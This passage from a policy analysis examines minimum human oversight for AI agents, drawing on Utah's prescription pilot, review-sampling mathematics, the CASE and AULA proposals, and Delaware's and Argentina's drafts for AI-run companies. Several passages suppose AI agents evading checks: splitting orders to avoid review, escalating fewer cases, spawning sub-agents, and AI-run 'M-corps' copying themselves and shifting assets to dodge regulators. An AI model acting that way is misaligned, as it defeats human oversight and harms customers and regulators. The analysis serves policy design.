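Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason for the first phase, but it did not address whether the later phases would be safe. For the later phases, the state pointed to other safeguards. The AI may not handle controlled substances or change a treatment, and it must pass conflicting or complex cases to a physician. The state also receives monthly reports and can cancel the pilot.

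Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's, because it must decide whether to start a treatment, which Doctronic's AI may not do. Yet its first stage covers only 100 patients, compared with 250 renewals per class of drug. The smaller number is defensible if a badly chosen acne cream does less harm than a badly chosen heart drug, but the choice of exactly 100 is arbitrary.

### What a sample can show

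If a system makes errors at a constant rate *p*, and a reviewer who notices every error examines *n* cases at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system gets 1% of cases wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 cases has a 63% chance of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 reviews. But if only one case in 10,000 goes badly wrong, 299 reviews have about a 3% chance of including such a case.

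| Random cases reviewed | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance if 1 in 10,000 is wrong | Highest plausible error rate if the reviewer finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| 250 | 92% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 29,956 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.01% |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. If Nolla's physician approved the first 100 patients' prescriptions without finding a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A clean record over 500 patients would lower that limit to 0.6%. Such a record is useful evidence about common mistakes, such as recommending too strong a cream, but it provides almost no evidence about a severe reaction that occurs once in 10,000 patients.

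How well a random sample measures an error rate depends on the number of cases in it, but its chance of catching one particular disaster depends on the share of all cases it covers. Suppose an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions and one of them is dangerous. Reviewing a random 10%, or 1,000 renewals, gives a very good estimate of the ordinary error rate but has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one. A firm would have to review nearly all the renewals to be confident of catching it. Rare and serious errors therefore need a different safeguard, such as barring the AI from renewing controlled substances or requiring a human to approve certain drugs.

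Sampling requirements burden small firms more than large ones. To rule out a 1% error rate each day, the imaginary broker-dealer must read 299 of its 20,000 conversations, which takes about ten hours at two minutes each. A competitor with 200,000 conversations a day would also have to read 299, while a start-up with 200 would have to read all of them. A law could let small firms spread the sample over a week or a month, but their customers would then wait longer for someone to discover a fault.

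These figures are also too optimistic, since real reviewers miss errors. If a tired reviewer notices only half of them, it takes 598 reviews instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding one. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, so a rule with stages should send the system back to an earlier stage after a major update.

The weekly sample in Utah's last stage has to detect a rising error rate as well as individual errors. If a physician reads 20 cases a week and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of seeing at least one error in a week goes from 18% to 64%. A single error in the sample could come from either rate, so the physician would need several weeks of results to tell them apart. A rule should therefore specify in advance how many errors in what period will stop the system, because otherwise everyone involved will be tempted to wait for another week of data.

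### A named human for each AI agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that firms limit what their AI agents can access, make people responsible for them, and decide when a human must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. It also recommends giving each agent an identity that the firm can trace to whoever is responsible for it.

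A law that required a named human for each AI agent or group of agents would take little effort to follow. The imaginary firm could list its 400 agents beside three names in an afternoon. Investigators would know whom to question, and a firm could not claim that an agent belonged to nobody. But the law would not make anyone check the agents' work, and the person named could be held liable for failures they had little power to prevent.

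A legislator could add a limit, such as 20 AI agents per person. A firm with 400 agents and a staff of three would then need 20 people, or it could keep its staff of three by merging the agents into 60 larger ones that do the same work. AI agents can also create temporary sub-agents for a single task, so the total might rise from 40 to 4,000 within hours. The number of agents is a poor basis for a ratio because developers decide what counts as one agent, whereas technicians and reactors are fairly stable units.

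### Oversight capacity as a condition of launch

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose measuring the work instead. They start from a principle that the cybernetician Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s: a controller can keep a system within bounds only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances it faces. People's capacity is more or less fixed, while the range of things AI agents can do grows with their number, tools and freedom. The framework therefore requires:

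human capacity × gain ≥ variety of AI agents' behaviour

Automated sorting, summaries and escalation help people supervise AI agents. A firm must meet the minimum of human oversight at its busiest time, not just on average, or it is not allowed to launch the agents. Each team supervises its own agents within company-wide limits, so that cases do not pile up at one central desk. The most serious alerts go directly to an accountable executive.

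When a firm makes it easier to launch AI agents, it launches more of them, and the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Adequate supervision may therefore become inadequate within months, even if nobody changes it. A legal minimum that applied only when the firm obtained its licence would not prevent this.

The condition is hard to apply because nobody has an agreed unit for "variety". If a regulator counts cases, the condition becomes an ordinary workload test. The imaginary firm's supervisors can finish 120 of 200 cases a day, so they would need tools that make them at least 1.67 times as productive. The firm would probably buy software and report a gain of 1.7. Unless someone tests that figure with planted errors, the condition is easy to meet on paper. Dividing supervision among teams also does little for a firm of three people, because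 each team would have only one person.

Telukunta and colleagues suggest a second control that a regulator could check more easily. A firm sets a target success rate, which implies a number of permitted errors:

permitted errors = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

If the target is 99.9% correct decisions, a firm that makes 20,000 decisions a day is allowed 20 errors a day. As it uses them up, it must give its AI agents less freedom and return more decisions to people. This ties the amount of human work to results, which rewards a small firm that has a reliable system. But the firm has to find its errors before it can count them, so poor monitoring makes its record look better. A firm ten times larger could also make 200 errors a day and still meet the target, although it would harm ten times as many people.

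Their evidence concerns how firms govern AI agents, not how many supervisors firms need. They classified 82% of documented failures in live use as spreading across more than one of the framework's layers, for example from one agent's mistake into a shared memory and on to overloaded staff. All 35 public deployments that they scored fell into the lowest band of their maturity scale. These findings support setting some minimum of human oversight, but they don't establish what that minimum should be.

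### Legal limits built into the system

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that people exercise most of their judgement in advance. Under its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), each AI agent is listed in a register and linked to a legal person, who approves machine-readable legal terms for it. Before an action takes effect, separate software checks it against the terms and can allow it, refuse it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* compares this to an investor who sets the prices at which shares should be bought and sold, and so has made the decision despite being absent when the trade happens.

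AULA also controls the number of escalations. If too many cases reach one person, the system narrows what the AI agent may do or requires a second approver. An AI component may learn from the person's past decisions, but it can only add restrictions to those in the terms. Sub-agents receive no more authority than the agent that created them, and revoking an agent's authority also revokes the authority of every agent below it, which removes much of the trouble with counting.

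One person could govern a very large number of actions in this way, so the cost per action would be low. The setup cost would be higher, because somebody has to build the register, persuade banks and suppliers to use it, and draft the terms. A large bank can pay lawyers to draft terms for each type of agent. A three-person firm would depend on standard terms, and might discover only later that they did not fit its business.

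A registered AI agent cannot easily evade this design, because it does not control the check. But avoiding registration is easy, since the only obstacle is businesses that refuse to deal with unregistered agents, and few will refuse while most agents are unregistered. The terms can also omit something important. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives the example of an agent that stays under its spending limit and deals only with approved businesses, but misleads customers about prices.

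AULA relies on several layers of protection, which work well together only if they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss 10% of unlawful acts would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same acts, for example by misreading a contract in the same way. The paper acknowledges this and describes a planned simulation to measure how much the layers achieve.

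### Thresholds by value, harm or reversibility

The simplest alternative is to require a human for certain actions, whatever the firm's size. EU law already tends toward this approach, since the duties that apply to an AI agent depend on what it does. Nannini and colleagues add that these duties also depend on whose rights the agent's actions affect.

The law could require a person to review every transaction above a set value. This threshold is easy to apply because software can check the amount. Suppose 40 of the imaginary firm's orders each day exceed $10,000 and a person needs six minutes to review each one. The reviews would take four hours a day, or eight if the business doubled. Unlike a ratio of people to agents, the threshold requires the same amount of oversight if the firm merges two agents or splits one.

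But firms could evade a dollar threshold by splitting transactions. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers split their deposits to avoid these reports so often that Congress made it a crime. An AI agent might learn to place two orders of $6,000 because smaller orders go through faster, even if no one intended to avoid review. A rule would have to apply to the total of related orders for the same customer over a day or a week.

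Transaction value is also only a rough measure of harm. Losing $9,000 could ruin a retired customer but would hardly matter to a hedge fund. An AI agent that overcharges 10,000 customers by $3 each takes $30,000, though no single transaction comes near the limit. A threshold based on predicted harm would track the risk more closely, but someone has to make the prediction, and a firm that makes its own saves money on oversight if the prediction is low.

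Reversibility is more practical because a firm can usually tell whether it could undo an action, and for how long. Sending a marketing email, deleting a database and transferring money abroad are difficult to reverse, while changing a price on a website is easy to reverse. A rule could require approval before an irreversible action above a modest value, and allow review afterwards where the firm can correct a mistake in time. The rule would still need to require review of a sample of routine conversations, because a mistake that is easy to correct at first can become irreversible, as the AI agent's false statement about the risky note did once the customer had lost half her money.

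| Proposal | Cost | How a firm could evade it | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named human for each AI agent or group | Very low | Name someone without time or power; merge agents to stay under a limit | Easy to meet, but may expose one person to blame |
| Capacity as a condition of launch (CASE) | Moderate, mainly measurement and testing | Overstate how much the tools help | Flexible, but separate teams are unrealistic |
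| Limits built into the system (AULA) | High at first, then low per action | Stay outside the register; draft loose terms | Depends on good standard terms |
| Approval above a threshold of value or harm | Grows with the number of large or risky actions | Split transactions; underestimate harm | Proportionate to the business |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Grows with the number of such actions | Describe an action as reversible | Proportionate, but someone must be available at all hours |

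### A minimum based on hours of work

None of these proposals gives a tested number of AI agents, decisions or customers per human supervisor. Any figure a legislature adopted today would be a guess, as most existing ratios were. A guess can still be useful if firms may replace it with something better, as FINRA's presumption and the NRC's exemptions allow.

The most promising unit for a legal minimum is an hour of competent human work. A regulator could presume that a firm needs enough supervisors to deal with every escalated case, approve every action above the threshold, and read a random sample of everything else. The table applies this to three firms. It assumes that AI agents escalate 1% of interactions, that 0.2% involve an order large enough to need approval, that each escalation or approval takes six minutes, and that each supervisor has six usable hours a day. The sample is 299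 conversations that take two minutes each to read, and the smallest firm may spread this reading over five days.

| Interactions a day | Escalated cases | Large orders | Random sample | Total | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 hours | 0.4 hours | 2 hours | 4.4 hours | 1 |
| 20,000 | 20 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | 34 hours | 6 |
| 200,000 | 200 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours | 250 hours | 42 |

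On these assumptions, the imaginary broker-dealer, with three people, has half the supervisors it needs. It could hire more, reduce its business, or apply for an exception. To get an exception, it would have to show, as NuScale did, that a smaller crew could do the job under pressure. The smallest firm would need only one supervisor under this formula, although a separate rule might still require two people in charge.

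A firm could still cheat by telling its AI agents to escalate fewer cases. Halving the rate would save the middle firm ten hours a day. The random sample is a partial defence because it would include some of the cases the agents should have escalated, and a regulator could raise the firm's minimum if it found too many. Firms might also move to a place without such a rule, but a financial regulator can apply the rule to any firm that wants to serve customers in its country.

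With 42 supervisors for 200,000 interactions a day, each would cover nearly 4,800. That is far fewer people than a conventional call centre would employ, though opponents would say it still removes much of the benefit of automation. Most of the cost comes from escalated cases, so a firm with a more reliable system would need fewer supervisors, provided it could prove the reliability.

Pilots are the most likely source of better numbers. Utah's AI office must report its findings to the legislature, and in its April response the Utah Department of Commerce invited the medical board to examine how often the AI and the physicians agree and how often the AI escalates. Those figures will cover prescription renewals and perhaps acne creams, so FINRA or the FCA would have to run their own pilots to learn how many conversations about risky notes one person can supervise.

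## What would proposed laws for AI-run companies require of humans?

Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws for companies that AI agents would run. Neither draft sets a minimum amount of human work. Delaware's relies mainly on capital, records and the state's power to close a company, while Argentina's reserves a few positions for people.

Neither text appears to be law yet. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that the Delaware text was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the state legislature. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, wrote on 7 December that the text had cleared a legislative subcommittee. That may mean a subcommittee of an advisory body, because a legislature's own committees normally take up a bill only after it is introduced. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*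 (2026), the local news site Spotlight Delaware thought it would likely be introduced in 2027.

### A company that nobody owns

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that US law already allowed a company with no human in control. In his scheme, a person forms an LLC, becomes its only member and adopts an operating agreement (the contract that governs an LLC) that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She then transfers money to the LLC and resigns. If the agreement lets the LLC continue without members, the program controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Some states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so Bayern suggested that two LLCs could own each other instead. Critics replied that courts would be unlikely to accept a result that legislators never intended.

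Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay took up the idea in a 2023 essay in the journal *Science*. They thought the legal system was readier for AI agents than many people believed. They preferred putting agents inside companies to banning powerful AI, because anyone harmed by an agent would then have a company to sue. Developers could train agents to follow the law, and train other agents to check their compliance. Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance, and has since helped present the Delaware proposal to the public.

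### What Delaware's draft would create

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with one owner, called the member, and one manager, which must be an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager would also be "an agent of the AIC" in the legal sense, so its acts would bind the company. The member would own the company and choose the agent, although *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposal as giving an AI agent its own legal entity.

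AICs would at first exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state relaxes certain rules for approved businesses. A committee with ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would normally decide on each application within 30 days. Each test could last up to 24 months and the sandbox up to 30 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment. An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. The committee could not waive a state agency's rules without that agency's approval. A state cannot waive federal rules, so a broker-dealer organised as an AIC would still need the registered principals that FINRA requires.

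In the sandbox, an AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity and excludes individuals from its definition of an entity. An AIC could therefore supply a hotel chain, but it could not sell to shoppers as Andon Market does, or sell the risky note to the retired customer in the earlier example.

### Which posts need a human?

| Post | Who can fill it | What they must do |
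|---|---|---|
| Manager | Only an AI agent | Run the business and document every action in a signed record |
| Member | During the trial, only a Delaware company or similar body | Keep the AIC funded, sign its filings and document its own actions |
| Member representative | A human | Act for the member and receive legal papers |
| Point of contact | A human | Deal with the regulator |
| Officer, director or managing agent of the registered agent | A human | Generally be in the Delaware office during business hours |

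The draft's general definition of a member includes individuals, but the sandbox admits only entities. One person could be both the member's representative and the point of contact. That person needs no knowledge of AI and has no duty to watch what the AI agent does. The only human who must be in a particular place works for the registered agent, a firm that must also serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs.

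An AIC with no member dissolves, which rules out the simplest version of Bayern's scheme. But the member can be an LLC that another LLC manages, and the draft does not require a human to control either LLC. The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but does not expressly stop it from owning an LLC that becomes the member, although the committee could refuse such an application.

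### When the member has to pay

The member's protection from liability depends largely on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, with enough capital for the work it does. It must hold at least a minimum amount in cash or similar assets, and it must also satisfy this condition:

total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital amount

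An AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The draft gives no figure for that minimum, but suppose it is $250,000. An AIC that sells food containers to restaurant companies has $600,000 in assets and $200,000 in debts, so it passes because it needs more than $450,000 in assets. Its AI agent then ships containers that melt, and the AIC owes the restaurants $900,000. Its liabilities rise to $1.1 million, so it now needs more than $1.35 million in assets and is at least $750,000 short.

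It is unclear whether the member must make up the difference. Under one section, the AIC's debts are solely its own. Other sections require the member to add whatever capital is necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and let the AIC's creditors enforce that obligation. Read literally, these would make the member pay for most large losses, leaving it little limited liability. A court would have to reconcile these provisions. Even if the member had to pay, the restaurants might recover little if it were itself a company with few assets. An applicant must prove it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft does not expressly require the member to keep any particular amount of its own capital afterwards.

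If the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred, the restaurants cannot hold the member liable merely because the AIC was its instrument or acted as its legal agent. If the capital was too low, the restaurants can argue either ground but must still persuade a court. Regardless of capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it caused or allowed business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

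"Willful" has an unusually broad meaning in the draft. It covers a violation by someone who should have known that the law prohibits that kind of conduct, a standard that comes close to carelessness. But the member must also have "used" the AIC to commit the violation, and a member that left everything to the AI agent would deny having done so.

The exception for business outside the stated purpose gives the member some reason to watch. If the container seller began lending money to restaurants, a member that never checked could be liable because it should have known. The exception would not apply if the AI agent lied about the containers, because it would still be selling containers.

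### What an AI agent would know

The draft presumes a guilty mind for offences that require one. It presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

If a supplier had emailed the agent a test report showing that the containers melt, the company would be presumed to know that they melt, even if the agent never used the report. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, would probably count as knowing the attendance policy it had forgotten, because it could still search for the text.

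The words "can derive" could cover much more, because a large language model could work out a vast number of facts if asked the right questions. The draft does not say what evidence would rebut the presumption. A human-run company faces no such general rule about everything its staff could have worked out, so in this respect an AIC would be easier to sue or prosecute.

The presumption about knowledge covers the AI agent and the company but not the member. To hold the member liable, a claimant would have to prove separately what the member knew or should have known. A state presumption also cannot change the intent that a federal crime such as computer hacking requires.

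### Does anyone have to supervise?

The Delaware General Assembly draft contains no express duty to supervise the AI agent. The closest provision says that the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Delaware's courts based directors' duty of oversight on the duty of loyalty, so they could hold that a member must at least try to monitor its manager. But only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so a careless member would have to sue itself. A receiver or bankruptcy trustee might bring the claim after a collapse, as the trustee did at Teligent. Even then, the operating agreement might already have excused ordinary carelessness. The draft lets the agreement excuse any breach except bad faith, intentional misconduct and willful violations, and the member would normally write the agreement alone.

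The definition of an AI agent could even discourage supervision. If a member had a person approve each order, someone could argue that the software no longer acted "without routine human supervision" and so could not be the manager. That would matter because a court can dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days. The definition is probably better read as describing what the software is able to do, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against too much human approval.

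The committee could fill part of the gap. Before it approves an application, it must decide whether the applicant has a sufficient plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" its product while protecting counterparties. It can attach conditions, so it could require a named person to read a sample of the AI agent's messages every week, or it could decide that automated monitoring is enough. The human supervision required would therefore vary from one approval to the next.

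The record-keeping requirement is firmer. The business must keep records of everything the AI agent receives or produces for at least two years after the business leaves the sandbox. At 20,000 interactions a day, a two-year test would leave records of 14.6 million interactions. The regulator may inspect these records, but nobody has to read them, and Knight Capital's 97 unread emails show that records achieve little by themselves.

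The public would see very little of this material because, as Quinn points out, many of the records that businesses submit would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. But if the state took all six months it is allowed for starting the sandbox, the sandbox law could expire before that report was due.

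### Stopping the company

The state's power to intervene would be much stronger than the member's duty to supervise. The Secretary of State, or a person she designates, could immediately suspend a test and order the AIC's dissolution if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the business had broken the law or was about to. Harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents would also be enough. The business could appeal to the committee, but not to a court under the state's administrative procedure law. Each applicant would have to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its AI agent, and describe how it would stop unauthorised activity in an emergency.

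These powers work best against harm that builds up over days, and would come too late for a sudden loss like the one at PocketOS.

If the AIC loses its AI manager, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. This is the draft's heaviest practical demand on people. A member whose only human is a part-time representative might suddenly have to take over thousands of orders that no person has been following. The draft does not require anyone to practise for this or keep enough staff to do it. Humans could manage an AIC only temporarily, whereas an ordinary Delaware corporation must always have a human director.

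### The dispute over the Delaware draft

Delaware Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay set out the proposal in *Fortune*. According to TechSpot, supporters argue that a legal identity would make autonomous systems traceable and give injured people someone to hold liable.

They can already sue an ordinary LLC, so that part of the argument is weak. The draft does add the capital requirement, the complete record, the presumptions about knowledge and a regulator that can close the company quickly. A restaurant with a $900,000 claim would probably prefer an AIC with assets and records to an LLC with neither.

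Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026. He warned, according to TechSpot, that putting AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. He asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and said his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification.

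Comer and Baker have a point about agency law. A restaurant supplier that uses an AI agent directly is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the software acted alone, an argument that failed for Air Canada. If the supplier formed an AIC and put the agent inside it, the AIC would be the main defendant, and the draft would block claims that the AIC had acted as the supplier's legal agent. A business can already achieve something similar with a subsidiary. But courts sometimes disregard a subsidiary that is a mere instrument of its parent, and the draft would limit their power to disregard an AIC that had enough capital. Whether this is too generous depends heavily on the minimum capital required, which nobody has yet set.

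Comer's request for documents on industry involvement also raises the question of Norm Ai's role. An AIC would have to keep complete records and show its regulator that it followed the law, so a company that sells compliance software could gain customers. Nay's public support does not establish that Norm Ai shaped the draft. Publishing the drafting history, including who proposed the liability shield, would help settle the question.

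Delaware has a financial interest too. According to TechSpot, Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees that AICs could bring in, and company taxes and fees already supply more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. The draft's annual tax is $1,000, so even 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million a year. Delaware would probably gain more by remaining the usual home for new companies. The Secretary of State, whose office would benefit from that, would also chair the committee and set the minimum capital.

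Comer may not finish his inquiry. Sprunt (2026), in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, identifies the Democrat Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair. Garcia could drop the inquiry or pursue it differently.

### Argentina keeps some human posts

President Javier Milei's government sent a bill to Argentina's Congress on 29 May 2026 as part of a wider reform of company law. The bill would require a company that does business through AI agents and needs no employees to include the word "Automated" in its name, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Milei promoted the idea in the *Financial Times* on 4 June as the "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but would not need them.

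Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would still require humans in some roles. The most autonomous type of company it covers runs on rules written into software and recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. According to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), even this company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter, who sets it up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at that stage. Article 260 of the bill would require its administrators to be human.

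The promoter's unlimited liability to third parties ends once the company is properly on the public register and takes over those obligations. The promoter could therefore leave before the software does any business. The administrators stay, but the bill makes them liable for intentional wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law, the company's constitution or its instructions. An administrator who paid no attention would be harder to hold liable, unless a court found that inattention itself broke the law.

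Argentina's bill therefore makes it easier than Delaware's draft does to identify a person in charge of the blockchain company, but it also doesn't say how closely that person must watch the software. The bill was still before Congress when Stanciuc wrote on 3 July. A separate proposal, the Argentine Chamber of Deputies' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and includes "human responsibility" in its title.

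### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, object to the whole idea. Their December 2026 paper, which Markovic describes, calls companies run by AI "machine corporations" or M-corps. Such a company has no manager whom a court could imprison, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine:

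expected fine = chance of getting caught × fine

If an illegal practice earns $5 million and carries a $20 million fine with a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is only $2 million. Human managers can make the same calculation, but they also have to consider prison. Raising the fine above $50 million would remove the expected profit, but not for a company that has only $1 million to lose.

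Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group files court challenges and moves assets to sister companies and to new companies created to hold those assets. Prosecutors might have to search millions or billions of documents of AI reasoning for evidence of intent. State bans on legal personhood for AI would not help much, because an M-corp is legally an ordinary company.

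*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a more relaxed view of AI-run corporations, arguing that governments already have an off-switch for them because a state can dissolve any corporation it has created. But dissolution ends only the company's legal existence, and the software could be running another company the same day. A state also cannot dissolve a company that another country created, although it can restrict that company's business within its own borders.

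Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic for another reason. They expect the AIs that control such companies to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so that over time the companies become stable entities that respond rationally to liability. This is plausible for a company with property, customers and a reputation to protect. It is less reassuring if a network of 1,000 companies shares the same goals, because the AIs could rationally sacrifice one company to protect the rest.

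Delaware's sandbox would make it difficult to copy AICs quickly, because each new product needs a separate application and each AIC needs approved funding. At the minimum of $250,000 each, a network of 1,000 AICs would tie up at least $250 million. Most of this protection comes from the sandbox, however. If Delaware later made AICs permanent and dropped the committee's approval, forming one would take little more than a certificate and the minimum capital.

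According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is a rule that each company must have a known person who truly controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also give AI agents IDs, like licence plates, in a national register that shows who supervises each one, and they would ban agents from reasoning in forms that humans can't follow. Companies that refuse to comply could lose access to banks under international standards against money laundering. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. The member representative in Delaware's draft would also fail their test, because the draft requires a human with a name and contact details but doesn't require that person to have real control.

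### Will oversight by directors matter less?

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects human oversight to matter less in law as automation spreads. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write instructions for every event. When a computer can work out the best decision, that discretion loses value, and owners can put detailed instructions in the company's charter for software to follow. Fagan's example is a newsletter that software compiles from the web, emails to subscribers and charges for. He thinks owners could hand even the broad monitoring of such a business to machines. Duties of loyalty and care would then matter less, and a manager would resemble a trustee who looks after property more than a director who makes business decisions.

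Fagan accepts that no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion and that some changes are impossible to foresee. He predicts full automation without human oversight only in certain areas.

His argument fits the newsletter better than it fits a shop like Andon Market. Luna's owners gave it discretion because they could not write a rule for each decision. That discretion was still a reason for oversight, even though Luna, as software, could owe no legal duty. For businesses of this kind, the law would need to put the duty on whoever appoints the AI agent and let someone else enforce it. Delaware's draft imposes that duty but largely omits a way for others to enforce it.

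Oversight is even harder if nobody knows who the owner is. Fagan points out that the newsletter would keep collecting payments if the record of its owners disappeared. He proposes that the first person to gain control of such software should become its owner, and that governments or charities should offer a bounty when the software is not worth owning without one. A regulator would then have someone to deal with, but to attract an owner for harmful software, the bounty would also have to cover the cost of supervising it or shutting it down.
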